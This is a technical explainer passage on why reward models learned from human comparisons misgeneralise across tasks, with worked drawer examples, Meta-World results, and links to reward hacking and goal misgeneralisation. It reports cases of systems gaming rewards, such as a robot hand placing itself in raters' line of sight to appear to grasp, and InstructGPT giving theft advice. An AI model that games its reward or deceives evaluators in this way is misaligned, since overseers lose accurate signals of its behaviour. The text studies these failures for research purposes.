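# Reward misgeneralisation across tasks: why a preference learned for one goal can fail on another

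## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what makes a task new

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a simulated robot or a language model, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, so researchers collect people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better and fit a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, to those judgements. Reward misgeneralisation occurs when the reward model ranks behaviour correctly on the task that supplied the judgements but wrongly on a new one. An agent trained with it on the new task then gets steadily better at the wrong behaviour. Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated robot arms, and further evidence comes from the reward models that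 developers use to train language models.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard method for learning a reward from comparisons comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They reasoned that "scramble an egg" is hard to express as a function of a robot's sensor readings, but most people can recognise the better of two attempts. They cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's trajectories, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions. A rater watched two clips and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair went unused. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

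The reward model gives every step of a clip a number, and the clip's score is the sum. To connect scores with labels, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. For clips A and B with scores R(A) and R(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

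Suppose clip A earns 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 over three steps, for a score of 2, and clip B earns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for a score of 1. Then the probability that the rater prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

The right-hand form of the equation depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where only the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step therefore changes none of the predictions, as long as the clips are equally long. For this reason, the team shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the agent on them. Multiplying the rewards does change the predictions. For example, doubling the scores to 4 and 2 keeps their order but raises the probability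 from 0.73 to 0.88.

Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that these probabilities match the labels. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$-\big[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

where μ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the total over all pairs, and each pair pushes the two scores apart or together in proportion to the error in the predicted probability: a push of 0.27 towards a wider gap in the first case, and of 0.73 in the opposite direction in the second. A tie pulls the scores level. Nothing in the loss names the goal, which enters only through the raters' choices.

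An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps concurrently. As the policy produced new trajectories, raters compared clips from them, and the researchers refitted the reward model to the growing set of labels. They found that these new comparisons kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Freezing a reward model and using it on another task removes that correction.

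Language-model developers follow the same two steps with written answers instead of clips. Their reward model receives the user's request along with the answer, as Razin, Wang and colleagues describe in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). The robot reward models described so far receive only what the robot observes and does.

### What can be new about a task

Here, a task is a goal together with the setting in which the agent pursues it. Researchers define tasks differently, so success on "new tasks" can mean different things in different papers. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jeen defines a task by its reward function alone. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Hejna and Sadigh also let tasks differ in their dynamics, meaning how actions change the state of the world, but keep the sets of possible states and actions fixed. In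 *PrefO2O* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues let those sets differ too, so the new task may involve a different robot.

Take a reward model fitted to comparisons of a robot arm opening a drawer. Its next task could be new in several ways:

- **A new goal.** The arm should now close the drawer. What the person wants has changed, and a clip of the drawer sliding outwards goes from good to bad.
- **New dynamics.** The drawer is heavier, or it sticks. The person still wants it open, but different movements will open it.
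- **New objects or scenery.** The handle has another shape, the drawer stands elsewhere, or the light is different. Again the wish is the same.
- **A new robot body.** The wish is the same, but the numbers that describe the robot's joints now mean something else. There may also be more or fewer of them, in which case the old model cannot take them as input at all.
- **A new kind of request to a language model.** A reward model fitted to comparisons of summaries has to score a mathematical proof. What makes an answer good has changed. (Another summary, on an unfamiliar subject, would mostly be a change of setting.)

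*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly distinguishes changes in starting state, dynamics, appearance and reward, using self-driving cars as an example. A new destination changes the reward, while a new city, worse weather or a different road surface changes the other factors. Moving a robot from a simulator into the real world probably doesn't change the reward.

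What counts as good generalisation depends on whether the setting or the goal has changed. If only the setting changes, the old preference is still right, and the reward model has to recognise good behaviour in an unfamiliar form. If the goal changes, the old preference may be wrong, and reproducing it faithfully would then make the model fail. Experiments seldom separate these cases. Of the 55 test environments in the 2021 survey, 20 varied the reward, and none varied the reward alone. We therefore can't tell from a bad result alone on a new task in one of those 20 whether the change of goal or the change of setting caused it.

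### Meta-World and scripted labels

Much of the robot evidence comes from one such environment, *Meta-World* (2019), a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. Its designers meant the tasks to be diverse but to share enough structure that learning some would help with others. Atari games, an earlier test bed, differ so much that training on several at once often hurt performance. All 50 Meta-World tasks use the same arm, the Sawyer, and they include closing a door, opening a drawer and picking up an object to place it elsewhere. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe two levels of variety, with the positions of objects and goals changing within a task and the job itself changing between tasks. The standard tests of generalisation train on 10 or 45 tasks, hold out five, and score the share of attempts that succeed. *METTA* (2026), a recent work on fast adaptation,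 still uses the benchmark and describes its tasks as differing in objective, object shape and the way objects respond to contact, while the robot and its available actions stay the same. Meta-World therefore mixes new goals with new objects and dynamics, and it cannot test transfer to a different robot.

Each Meta-World task comes with a hand-written reward, so researchers can label clips without human raters. They add up the reward over each of two clips and record a preference, called a scripted label, for the clip with the larger sum. Christiano and colleagues used scripted labels as a comparison for their human ones. Scripted labels have since become the norm because they are free and instant, and because researchers can check the trained agent against the reward that produced them.

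Scripted labels are also cleaner than the ones people provide. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses simulated teachers with human failings. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another chooses partly at random, and others skip pairs in which neither clip is any good, declare near-equal clips tied, or give extra weight to the end of a clip. Two leading algorithms that did well with correct labels often did poorly when some labels were wrong. In *MENTOR* (2024), human and scripted labels disagreed on 10% to 20% of comparisons, although both kinds helped the learning algorithm about equally in the two environments where the paper compared them. Hejna and Sadigh found that the pairs an algorithm selects as most informative often look identical to real users, so they let users skip questions.

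McLean and colleagues found that Meta-World's hand-written rewards had been changed without notice. The pick-and-place reward peaks at around 1,200 per step in the old version and at 10 in the new one. PaCo, a multi-task algorithm, succeeded 26.2% of the time on the ten-task set with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new. When a paper on Meta-World reports agreement with the "true" reward, it therefore means agreement with a particular version of a hand-written reward.

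### Measuring whether a reward generalises

There are three common measures of a learned reward. Label accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the model puts in the right order. It needs only labels, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a main reason why it dominates the evaluation of language-model reward models. Correlation compares learned rewards with true ones, so it requires a setting where the true reward is known, usually a simulator. The most direct measure is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how well the policy does the task. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports the last two, using the rewards built into its simulated environments as the truth.

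The measures can diverge widely. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on videos and written instructions from 45 Meta-World tasks and used it to label pairs of clips from the other five. For each of those five tasks, they fitted a reward model to 100 labels and trained a policy on it, once with VLP's labels and once with scripted ones.

| Held-out task | Accuracy of VLP labels | Correlation with scripted labels | Policy success, VLP labels | Policy success, scripted labels |
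|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 93.0% | 0.581 | 90.1% | 72.6% |
| Door Close | 100.0% | 1.000 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Drawer Close | 96.0% | 0.438 | 64.9% | 49.3% |
| Faucet Close | 100.0% | 1.000 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Window Open | 98.0% | 0.571 | 69.7% | 62.4% |

The task with the least accurate labels had the most successful policy. On Faucet Close, the labels were perfect, but the policy still failed about half the time. A different algorithm, which learns the policy directly from labels without fitting a reward, reached 80.0% success with the same labels, so the shortfall arose after the labelling. On Drawer Close, the labels had 96% agreement but a reported correlation of only 0.438. The correlation would be about 0.92 if the labels were evenly split between the first clip and the second. The split may have been uneven, which would let a few errors lower the correlation sharply.

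On Button Press, VLP's labels disagreed with the scripted ones on 7% of pairs but produced a clearly better policy than the scripted labels did. (The gap on Window Open is about as large as the variation between runs, so it's weaker evidence.) Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward doesn't represent the goal of pressing the button very well. If they are right, a label that improves on the scripted one is sometimes scored as a mistake.

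Such gaps arise partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also requires the scores to be some distance apart. Razin and colleagues proved that if a reward model barely separates the answers that the current policy is likely to give, training is very slow, however accurate the model is. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum tenfold. They also proved that, for a simplified kind of policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to train on than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory. Because the likely answers differ between policies, a reward model that works for one language model may work poorly for another.

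Some wrong rankings do more damage than others. Shang and colleagues show that a mistaken score for an answer the policy almost never gives has almost no effect. Scoring a mediocre but likely answer too low can even help, because it stops the policy from settling on that answer. Their measures that weighted errors by harm usually tracked the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the link could still be weak. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise concludes that accuracy alone can miss over-optimisation, where a policy raises the learned score without a matching gain in the true one. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between label accuracy and performance after training was only 0.366 on one benchmark, but all the reward models there scored between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find.

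When a learned reward is judged by policy success, the result depends on which policy is tested. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze a learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they trained the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons, raising its total from 1 million steps to 8 million. The original policy ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward ran worse, even though the task was the same. They suspect that the heavily trained policy supplied clips of mostly good running, which left the reward model with little information about the clumsy movements a new policy makes early in training. Training on a new task often starts from scratch, so the retrained policy is the relevant test of transfer, and a good score for the original policy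 is weak evidence.

### The cost of fresh labels

The usual way to avoid this problem is to collect new labels whenever the task changes. Wang and colleagues describe this as typical practice and as a basic limit on how far the method can scale. It was manageable for the simpler robot tasks of 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task, at three to five seconds each. Manipulation tasks need more comparisons. PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm from 2021, needed 25,000 to learn to open a drawer, according to Hejna and Sadigh, and some Meta-World tasks took up to 50,000. Those labels were scripted, but at the pace of the 2017 raters, one person would need between 21 and 35 hours to make 25,000 comparisons. This is the practical reason for trying to reuse a reward model, or the labels behind it, on new tasks, even though Liu and colleagues consider preferences defined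 by a single goal too rigid to transfer.

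## Why preferences defined by one goal give wrong answers for another

Liu and colleagues give their claim that single-goal preferences are too rigid to transfer only two sentences. It is their motivation for making the goal an input, and they neither derive it nor test it on its own. The argument behind it goes roughly like this:

1. Each preference label records which of two trajectories is better for one goal, such as opening a drawer.
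2. The reward model receives the trajectories but not the goal.
3. Fitting the model to the labels therefore gives it the ordering that suits that goal.
4. A new goal reverses the right answer for some pairs of trajectories.
5. On those pairs the model is wrong, and more labels for the old goal won't correct it.

The argument depends mostly on two assumptions, either of which can be false: that the input doesn't include the goal, and that the new goal reverses the preference in some pairs. A small example shows what happens when both are true.

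### One drawer, two goals

Suppose a robot arm leaves a drawer open by 0, 10 or 20 cm, and a reward model scores the final position. When the task is to open the drawer, raters prefer 20 cm to 10 cm and 10 cm to 0 cm. A model that gives 20 cm a score of 2, 10 cm a score of 1 and 0 cm a score of 0 ranks every pair correctly.

Now the task is to close the drawer. Raters prefer 0 cm to 10 cm, and both to 20 cm, but the model's scores haven't changed, so it gets all three pairs wrong. Label accuracy drops from 100% to 0%, where guessing would give 50%. An agent that trains on this reward pulls the drawer out as far as it will go. Multiplying the scores by −1 would make them perfect for the new task, so the only missing information is which of the two goals applies.

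More labels for opening make the model more confident in an answer that is wrong for closing. If the labels never contradict each other, the loss keeps falling as the scores spread apart. Widening the gap between the scores for 20 cm and 0 cm from 2 to 4 lowers the loss on an opening label from 0.13 to 0.02, but raises the loss on a closing label from 2.13 to 4.02.

A change of goal can also reverse only some of the pairs. If the person wants the drawer half open, 10 cm beats both 0 cm and 20 cm, which tie with each other. The opening model correctly ranks 10 cm above 0 cm, but it wrongly ranks 20 cm above 10 cm and ranks 20 cm far above 0 cm, although those two positions are equally bad. Its agent still pulls the drawer out to 20 cm.

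### Pooling the labels of both tasks

The obvious response is to collect labels for both tasks and fit one model to all of them. This doesn't work if the goal is still missing from the input. Take the pair 20 cm and 0 cm. Let *p* be the share of labels that favour 20 cm, and let *d* be the score of 20 cm minus the score of 0 cm. Each label pushes the two scores in proportion to the error in the predicted probability, so the pushes balance where that probability equals *p*, which gives

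$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With an even split, *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, the same as predicting 50% every time. The two sets of labels cancel out, so the reward gives an agent no reason to move the drawer either way.

With 80% opening labels and 20% closing labels, *d* is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model now ranks 20 cm above 0 cm, which is right for every opening label and wrong for every closing label. The average loss is 0.50, made up of 0.22 on the opening labels and 1.61 on the closing ones. On held-out labels in the same proportions, the model scores 80%. A developer who saw only that figure might take it for a decent model with noisy raters, but it is a reward for opening drawers. (Fitting all three positions together gives gaps of 0.97 for each 10 cm and 1.94 for the full 20 cm, because three scores can't put the same gap between every pair. The order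 is the same.)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as one case of a general problem. They use "hidden context" for any information that affects people's labels but that the reward model does not receive, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or which criterion the rater applied. A missing task goal also fits this definition. They proved that, with unlimited labels and evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley–Terry model that can assign any scores will order items by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An item's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives. With the 80/20 labels, the Borda counts are 80% for 20 cm, 50% for 10 cm and 20% for 0 cm.

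This kind of averaging can favour an outcome that hardly anyone wanted. Suppose 45% of the labels come from opening the drawer, 45% from closing it and 10% from leaving it half open. Then 10 cm beats 20 cm in 55% of the labels and also beats 0 cm in 55%, so it gets the highest score. An agent trained on this reward leaves the drawer half open, although that is only second best for the tasks that supplied 90% of the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave that information out, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

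How badly must a single reward model do on two opposed tasks? The answer depends slightly on how we count ties. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model? (2025)* counts a correctly ordered pair as 1, a wrongly ordered pair as 0 and a tie as one half. Take any pair on which the two tasks strictly disagree. If the model scores one item higher, it is right for one task and wrong for the other. If it scores them equally, it earns one half on each. Either way the total over the two tasks is 1, so if the tasks are equally frequent, average accuracy on the disputed pairs is exactly one half. (If a tie counts as an error, it is at most one half.)

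When the tasks are equally frequent and disagree on a fraction *q* of all pairs, the best possible overall accuracy is 1 − *q*/2. When one task is more frequent, the best possible accuracy on the pairs they disagree on equals that task's share, which is why the 80/20 model could reach 80%.

The proof assumes only that the score doesn't depend on the goal, so a bigger network, more labels or a better loss function would not raise the limit. Adding the goal as an input can remove it. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) trained one reward function for many household tasks, giving it both the robot's view and a command such as "go to the fruit bowl". A model of this type can give 20 cm a high score under "open" and a low score under "close".

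### Preferences that tasks share

Many preferences don't depend on the goal. Nobody wants the arm to hit the cabinet, whether the drawer should end up open or shut. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) worked out when such preferences are preserved after different users' preferences are pooled. In their setup, each user has a personal reward that depends on their goal, and all users share a penalty *K* for every unsafe step. They call a pair of trajectories consistent if all users rank it the same way.

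Lin and Brown proved that if the penalty is more than 2*L* times the largest personal reward at any step, where *L* is the number of steps, every pair of one safe and one unsafe trajectory is consistent, and a model fitted to unlimited pooled labels scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. Personal rewards can favour one trajectory over another by at most that amount, so the penalty for a single unsafe step outweighs any difference in personal rewards. For a clip of 50 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty has to exceed 100. The theorem therefore covers near-absolute prohibitions but gives no such guarantee for milder shared preferences, such as not wasting motion.

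Their other theorem is less encouraging. If one goal supplies a large enough share of the labels, the learned ordering matches that goal's ordering on every pair, including the disputed ones. For three drawer positions the threshold works out at two-thirds, whatever the remaining labels favour. (If they all come from the exact opposite goal, anything above one half is enough.)

Lin and Brown checked both results on two simulated tasks, with ten times as much data from the majority as from the other users. In one task, the majority wanted an agent to stay still and the others wanted it to move fast, but everyone wanted it to avoid certain regions. In the other, the majority wanted the HalfCheetah robot to run forwards and the others wanted it to run backwards, but everyone wanted it to stay under a speed limit. The learned rewards ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, and the majority's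 behaviour above everyone else's. Reusing these rewards on a new task would therefore carry over the majority's goal along with the shared preference.

This narrows the rigidity claim to pairs that the goals rank differently, but it doesn't help the trained agent much. Training pushes a policy towards the highest-ranked outcome, which usually depends on the goal. Suppose the arm can reach each of three drawer positions with or without a collision, giving six outcomes and 15 pairs. A model that learned to open drawers and avoid collisions, with any collision ranked below any collision-free outcome, is then tested on closing drawers. It correctly ranks the nine pairs that compare a collision-free outcome with a collision, and gets the other six wrong. Its label accuracy on the new task is 60%, but its agent pulls the drawer fully open without touching the cabinet. Adding more kinds of accident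 to the test would raise the accuracy without changing what the agent does.

One of Liu and colleagues' results fits poorly with their claim. They trained VLP, their preference model, partly on comparisons across tasks, in which a clip of the task named in the instruction should beat a clip of some other task. When they left these comparisons out, the model still correctly ordered 96.2% of the within-task pairs on five tasks it had never seen, compared with 97.4% for the full model. But accuracy on pairs from two different tasks fell from 91.7% to 63.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that without the cross-task comparisons, the model became an ordinary preference model that ignores the instruction. If they're right, a model with a rigid definition of "better" ordered pairs within new tasks almost perfectly.

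The choice of clips probably explains much of this. They came from a competent scripted controller, the same kind of controller stopped halfway through the task, and random movements. A general preference for purposeful, finished movement would order most of those pairs correctly, whatever the goal. Switching to another goal would probably change the right answer for few of them. The cross-task pairs are a harder test because the right answer for the same two clips reverses when the instruction changes. If each pair appeared equally often with either instruction, a model that ignored the instruction would score 50%. The model scored 63.0%, so it was probably still making some use of the instruction, although the test may not have been balanced in this way.

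### When the input gives the goal away

The argument also assumes that the reward model has no access to the goal, but sometimes the model can infer it. A drawer that the robot has to close must start open, so a model that receives the whole clip can infer the goal from the first frame. A model that scores each step separately can't do this unless the current observation records how the drawer started. If the drawer starts at 10 cm, either goal is possible, so neither kind of model can infer the goal from the starting position. Benchmarks in which every task has its own objects and starting positions make the goal easy to infer, so good transfer on them is weak evidence that a reward model can work without information about the goal.

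A language-model reward model receives the user's request but may not receive the standard the raters used. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters picked the more helpful answer and others picked the less harmful one. These standards can favour different answers to a dangerous request, and a single reward model that receives only the request and the answer has the same problem as the drawer model with pooled labels. The researchers' proposed method estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number, and it detected the conflict without being given the standard each rater had applied. A cautious developer can treat a wide range as a warning and penalise those answers, but the method doesn't identify which standard applies in a given case.

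A broader objection is that raters preferred an open drawer only when it served their purpose. They would want it open to get a fork and shut when dinner is over. A good enough model of what people want in general would then be right in both tasks, without a task label.

This is correct in principle, but the model would need evidence of what the person wants now, such as a hand reaching for the cutlery, and that evidence would serve the same purpose as the task label. If the clip shows only an arm and a drawer open by 10 cm, the model can't work out what the person wants, however much it knows about people. The model would also need training data in which people's wishes vary. Labels from the opening task alone fit "open is good" just as well as "what the person wants is good", an example of the wider problem that preference data can leave the reward undetermined.

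*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, she wants video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes the difficulty as fundamental. People's judgements depend on circumstances that are hard to include in the training examples, and their preferences change over time. The paper also cites a 2016 proof that binary comparisons can't identify a mixture of several reward functions without additional context.

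### Misspecification, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

A robot can fail at a drawer task for other reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The simplest reason is a misspecified reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* defines misspecification as any case in which the training reward fails to preserve the ordering of the true objective. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to open a drawer and rewards it for keeping its gripper close to the handle. That reward ranks a robot clutching the handle of a shut drawer above one that has opened the drawer and moved away, so it is wrong even for the task the engineer wrote it for. Human labels can have the same fault. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight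 instead of moving towards the object.

Better labels for the same task would fix both of these problems, but they wouldn't help the opening model score closing, because its labels were already correct and it reproduces them accurately. By the 2026 definition, its scores are well specified for opening but become misspecified when somebody reuses them for closing.

Reward hacking happens later, while the policy trains. The same 2026 work describes it as optimisation that raises the training reward while degrading the true objective. With the gripper reward, the robot first learns to reach the handle, and it probably opens the drawer more often as a side effect. Later it learns that holding the handle without moving earns the most reward, and it stops pulling. The reward was wrong from the start, but the hacking began only when the policy learned to exploit the error.

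An agent trained to close a drawer using a reward learned for opening one earns more reward as the true result gets worse, which technically fits the description of reward hacking. But the agent is doing exactly what the raters asked for when they labelled the opening task, not exploiting a loophole. Casper and colleagues treat misspecification and misgeneralisation as causes of reward hacking. A common defence in language models is to penalise the policy for moving far from where it started. That would weaken the drawer agent's tendency to open the drawer, but wouldn't teach it to close the drawer.

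In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is correct but the policy pursues a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define it as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were maximising a different reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, although the reward function would still have rewarded it for reaching the coin.

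The drawer version requires a correct reward for opening the drawer and a coincidence in training. Suppose the drawer in training always has the only red handle in the room. If the red handle in a new kitchen is on a cupboard, the robot skilfully opens the cupboard and receives no reward.

The robot that opens the cupboard gets a low reward, so anyone monitoring the reward can tell that something is wrong. In reward misgeneralisation, by contrast, the robot that opens a drawer it should have closed gets a high learned reward, and that reward rises as its behaviour gets worse.

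The remedies differ as well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, because those levels gave the agent a chance to learn that the coin mattered and the end of the level didn't. Mixing 2% closing labels into the drawer data would help almost not at all. By the formula for pooled labels, the gap between 20 cm and 0 cm would be ln 49, or about 3.9, so the model would still favour the open drawer.

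Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It had trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did worse than if it had acted at random, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was getting. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

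Shah and colleagues attribute specification gaming, their term for exploiting a flawed reward, to incorrect feedback. They argue that goal misgeneralisation comes from feedback that is correct but compatible with several goals, so that training can pick the wrong one. The single-goal reward model doesn't quite fit either description. Its labels are correct for the task that produced them, but if the clips look the same under both goals, no function of the clip alone is right for both opening and closing, so training had no better function to pick. It also differs from a reward model that relies on a spurious feature, where a better function of the same input does exist.

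Real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training questions were mostly innocent ones, for which "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. That would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers had been noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open. A third possibility is that the raters would have rejected the answer but the reward model scored it too highly. Deciding between these explanations would require the raters' labels for such questions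 and the reward model's scores for the answers.

Errors in the reward model are also hard to distinguish from errors in the policy's goal when an agent uses a learned reward model to plan, because they are then the same error. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks the plan with the best predicted reward. Better predictions normally help such an agent in new situations, but if its reward model is biased, they make it better at reaching the wrong goal. For example, a planning robot with a reward for opening drawers would get more reliable at pulling out a drawer it should shut as it learned how the drawer sticks.

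Casper and colleagues use "reward misgeneralization" for reward models that represent human judgement poorly even though their training labels were correct. They list it separately from misgeneralisation by the policy and from misspecification, in which they include judgements that depend on context missing from the data. The drawer example fits both reward misgeneralisation, because the labels for opening it are correct, and misspecification, because the goal is context missing from the data.

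Recent overviews mostly divide these failures into two categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the goal given to a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same terms and notes that both failures can occur together. But it attributes many cases of misspecification to under-specified goals, whereas Shah and colleagues associate underspecification with goal misgeneralisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the causes of misaligned behaviour into incorrect training inputs, such as the data or the reward function, and flaws in the model's own cognition, and warns that the two may not separate cleanly.

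Reward misspecification and misgeneralisation can't be cleanly separated when the reward is learned, because two models are involved. A reward model that fails on a new task gives the policy an incorrect reward, an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. But the reward model is itself trained, and it may have generalised wrongly from correct labels.

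## What comparisons cannot reveal about the reward

A reward model can also fail when the goal stays the same and only the setting changes. Even with unlimited correct labels, several rewards may fit the data equally well, a problem called partial identifiability. These rewards may agree in the old setting but disagree in the new one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how precisely several common kinds of data can identify a reward. They describe a data source as a function *f* that takes the true reward R and returns everything an algorithm could observe with unlimited samples. For comparisons, f(R) gives the probability, for every pair of trajectories, that a rater prefers one to the other. An algorithm that fits these data perfectly finds some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R), but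 R′ may not be R. Rewards with the same value of *f* form a class, and no amount of data from that source can distinguish between them.

Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Let *g* be a function that takes a reward and returns what the user needs, such as the best policy in a particular environment. The learned reward is safe for that use if

$$f(R') = f(R) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R)$$

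Every reward in the class has to give the same result. For example, doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so a user who only wants the best policy doesn't need to know the reward's scale.

The same true reward R appears on both sides of this condition. The theory therefore applies when the drawer is heavier or the building is unfamiliar, but not when the task changes from opening drawers to closing them.

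### Potential shaping and S′-redistribution

Most of the ambiguity comes from two ways of altering a reward. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state s′. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards.

Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

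$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. Suppose a robot reaches for a drawer handle, which earns 0, and then opens the drawer, which earns 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If we give the state "hand on the handle" a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0, reaching the handle earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and opening the drawer earns 10 − 5 = 5. The return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is still 9. Over a complete trajectory, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, so the best policy stays the same under any dynamics.

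However, the cancellation depends on the discount factor. Suppose the robot could instead press a button that earns 6 at once. With γ = 0.9, opening the drawer is better under both rewards. With γ = 0.5, opening the drawer returns 5 under the original reward, so the robot should press the button. Under the shaped reward, opening the drawer returns 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, so the robot should open it. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a general version in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If potential shaping can't be detected from a data source, that source can't guarantee the right policy under any other discount factor, provided that the agent's choice of action affects the next state in at least one state.

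S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action and keeps the average the same. If τ(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big]$$

Suppose pulling a drawer opens it half the time and the drawer sticks otherwise. One reward gives 2 for opening and 0 for sticking, and another does the reverse. Pulling earns 1 on average under both, so they give an expert the same reason to pull, and watching the expert can't reveal which is correct. On a drawer that always opens, pulling earns 2 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Transitions with zero probability don't affect the average, so their rewards can take any value.

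A rater can tell these two rewards apart by comparing a clip of the drawer opening with a clip of it sticking. In this respect, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations.

### What comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues proved exactly how much. Their main theorems assume unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
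| Noisy comparisons of clips | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories from the start | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Rewards of impossible transitions; at least the reward's scale, and in some environments everything except which single steps earn more, less or nothing |
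| The full policy of an expert who takes better actions more often | Potential shaping; S′-redistribution |

The proof for clips is to compare each possible step with an empty clip, which scores 0. If raters prefer the step with probability *p*, its reward is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 0.73 means a reward of about 1. These comparisons recover the whole reward, except for steps that can't happen.

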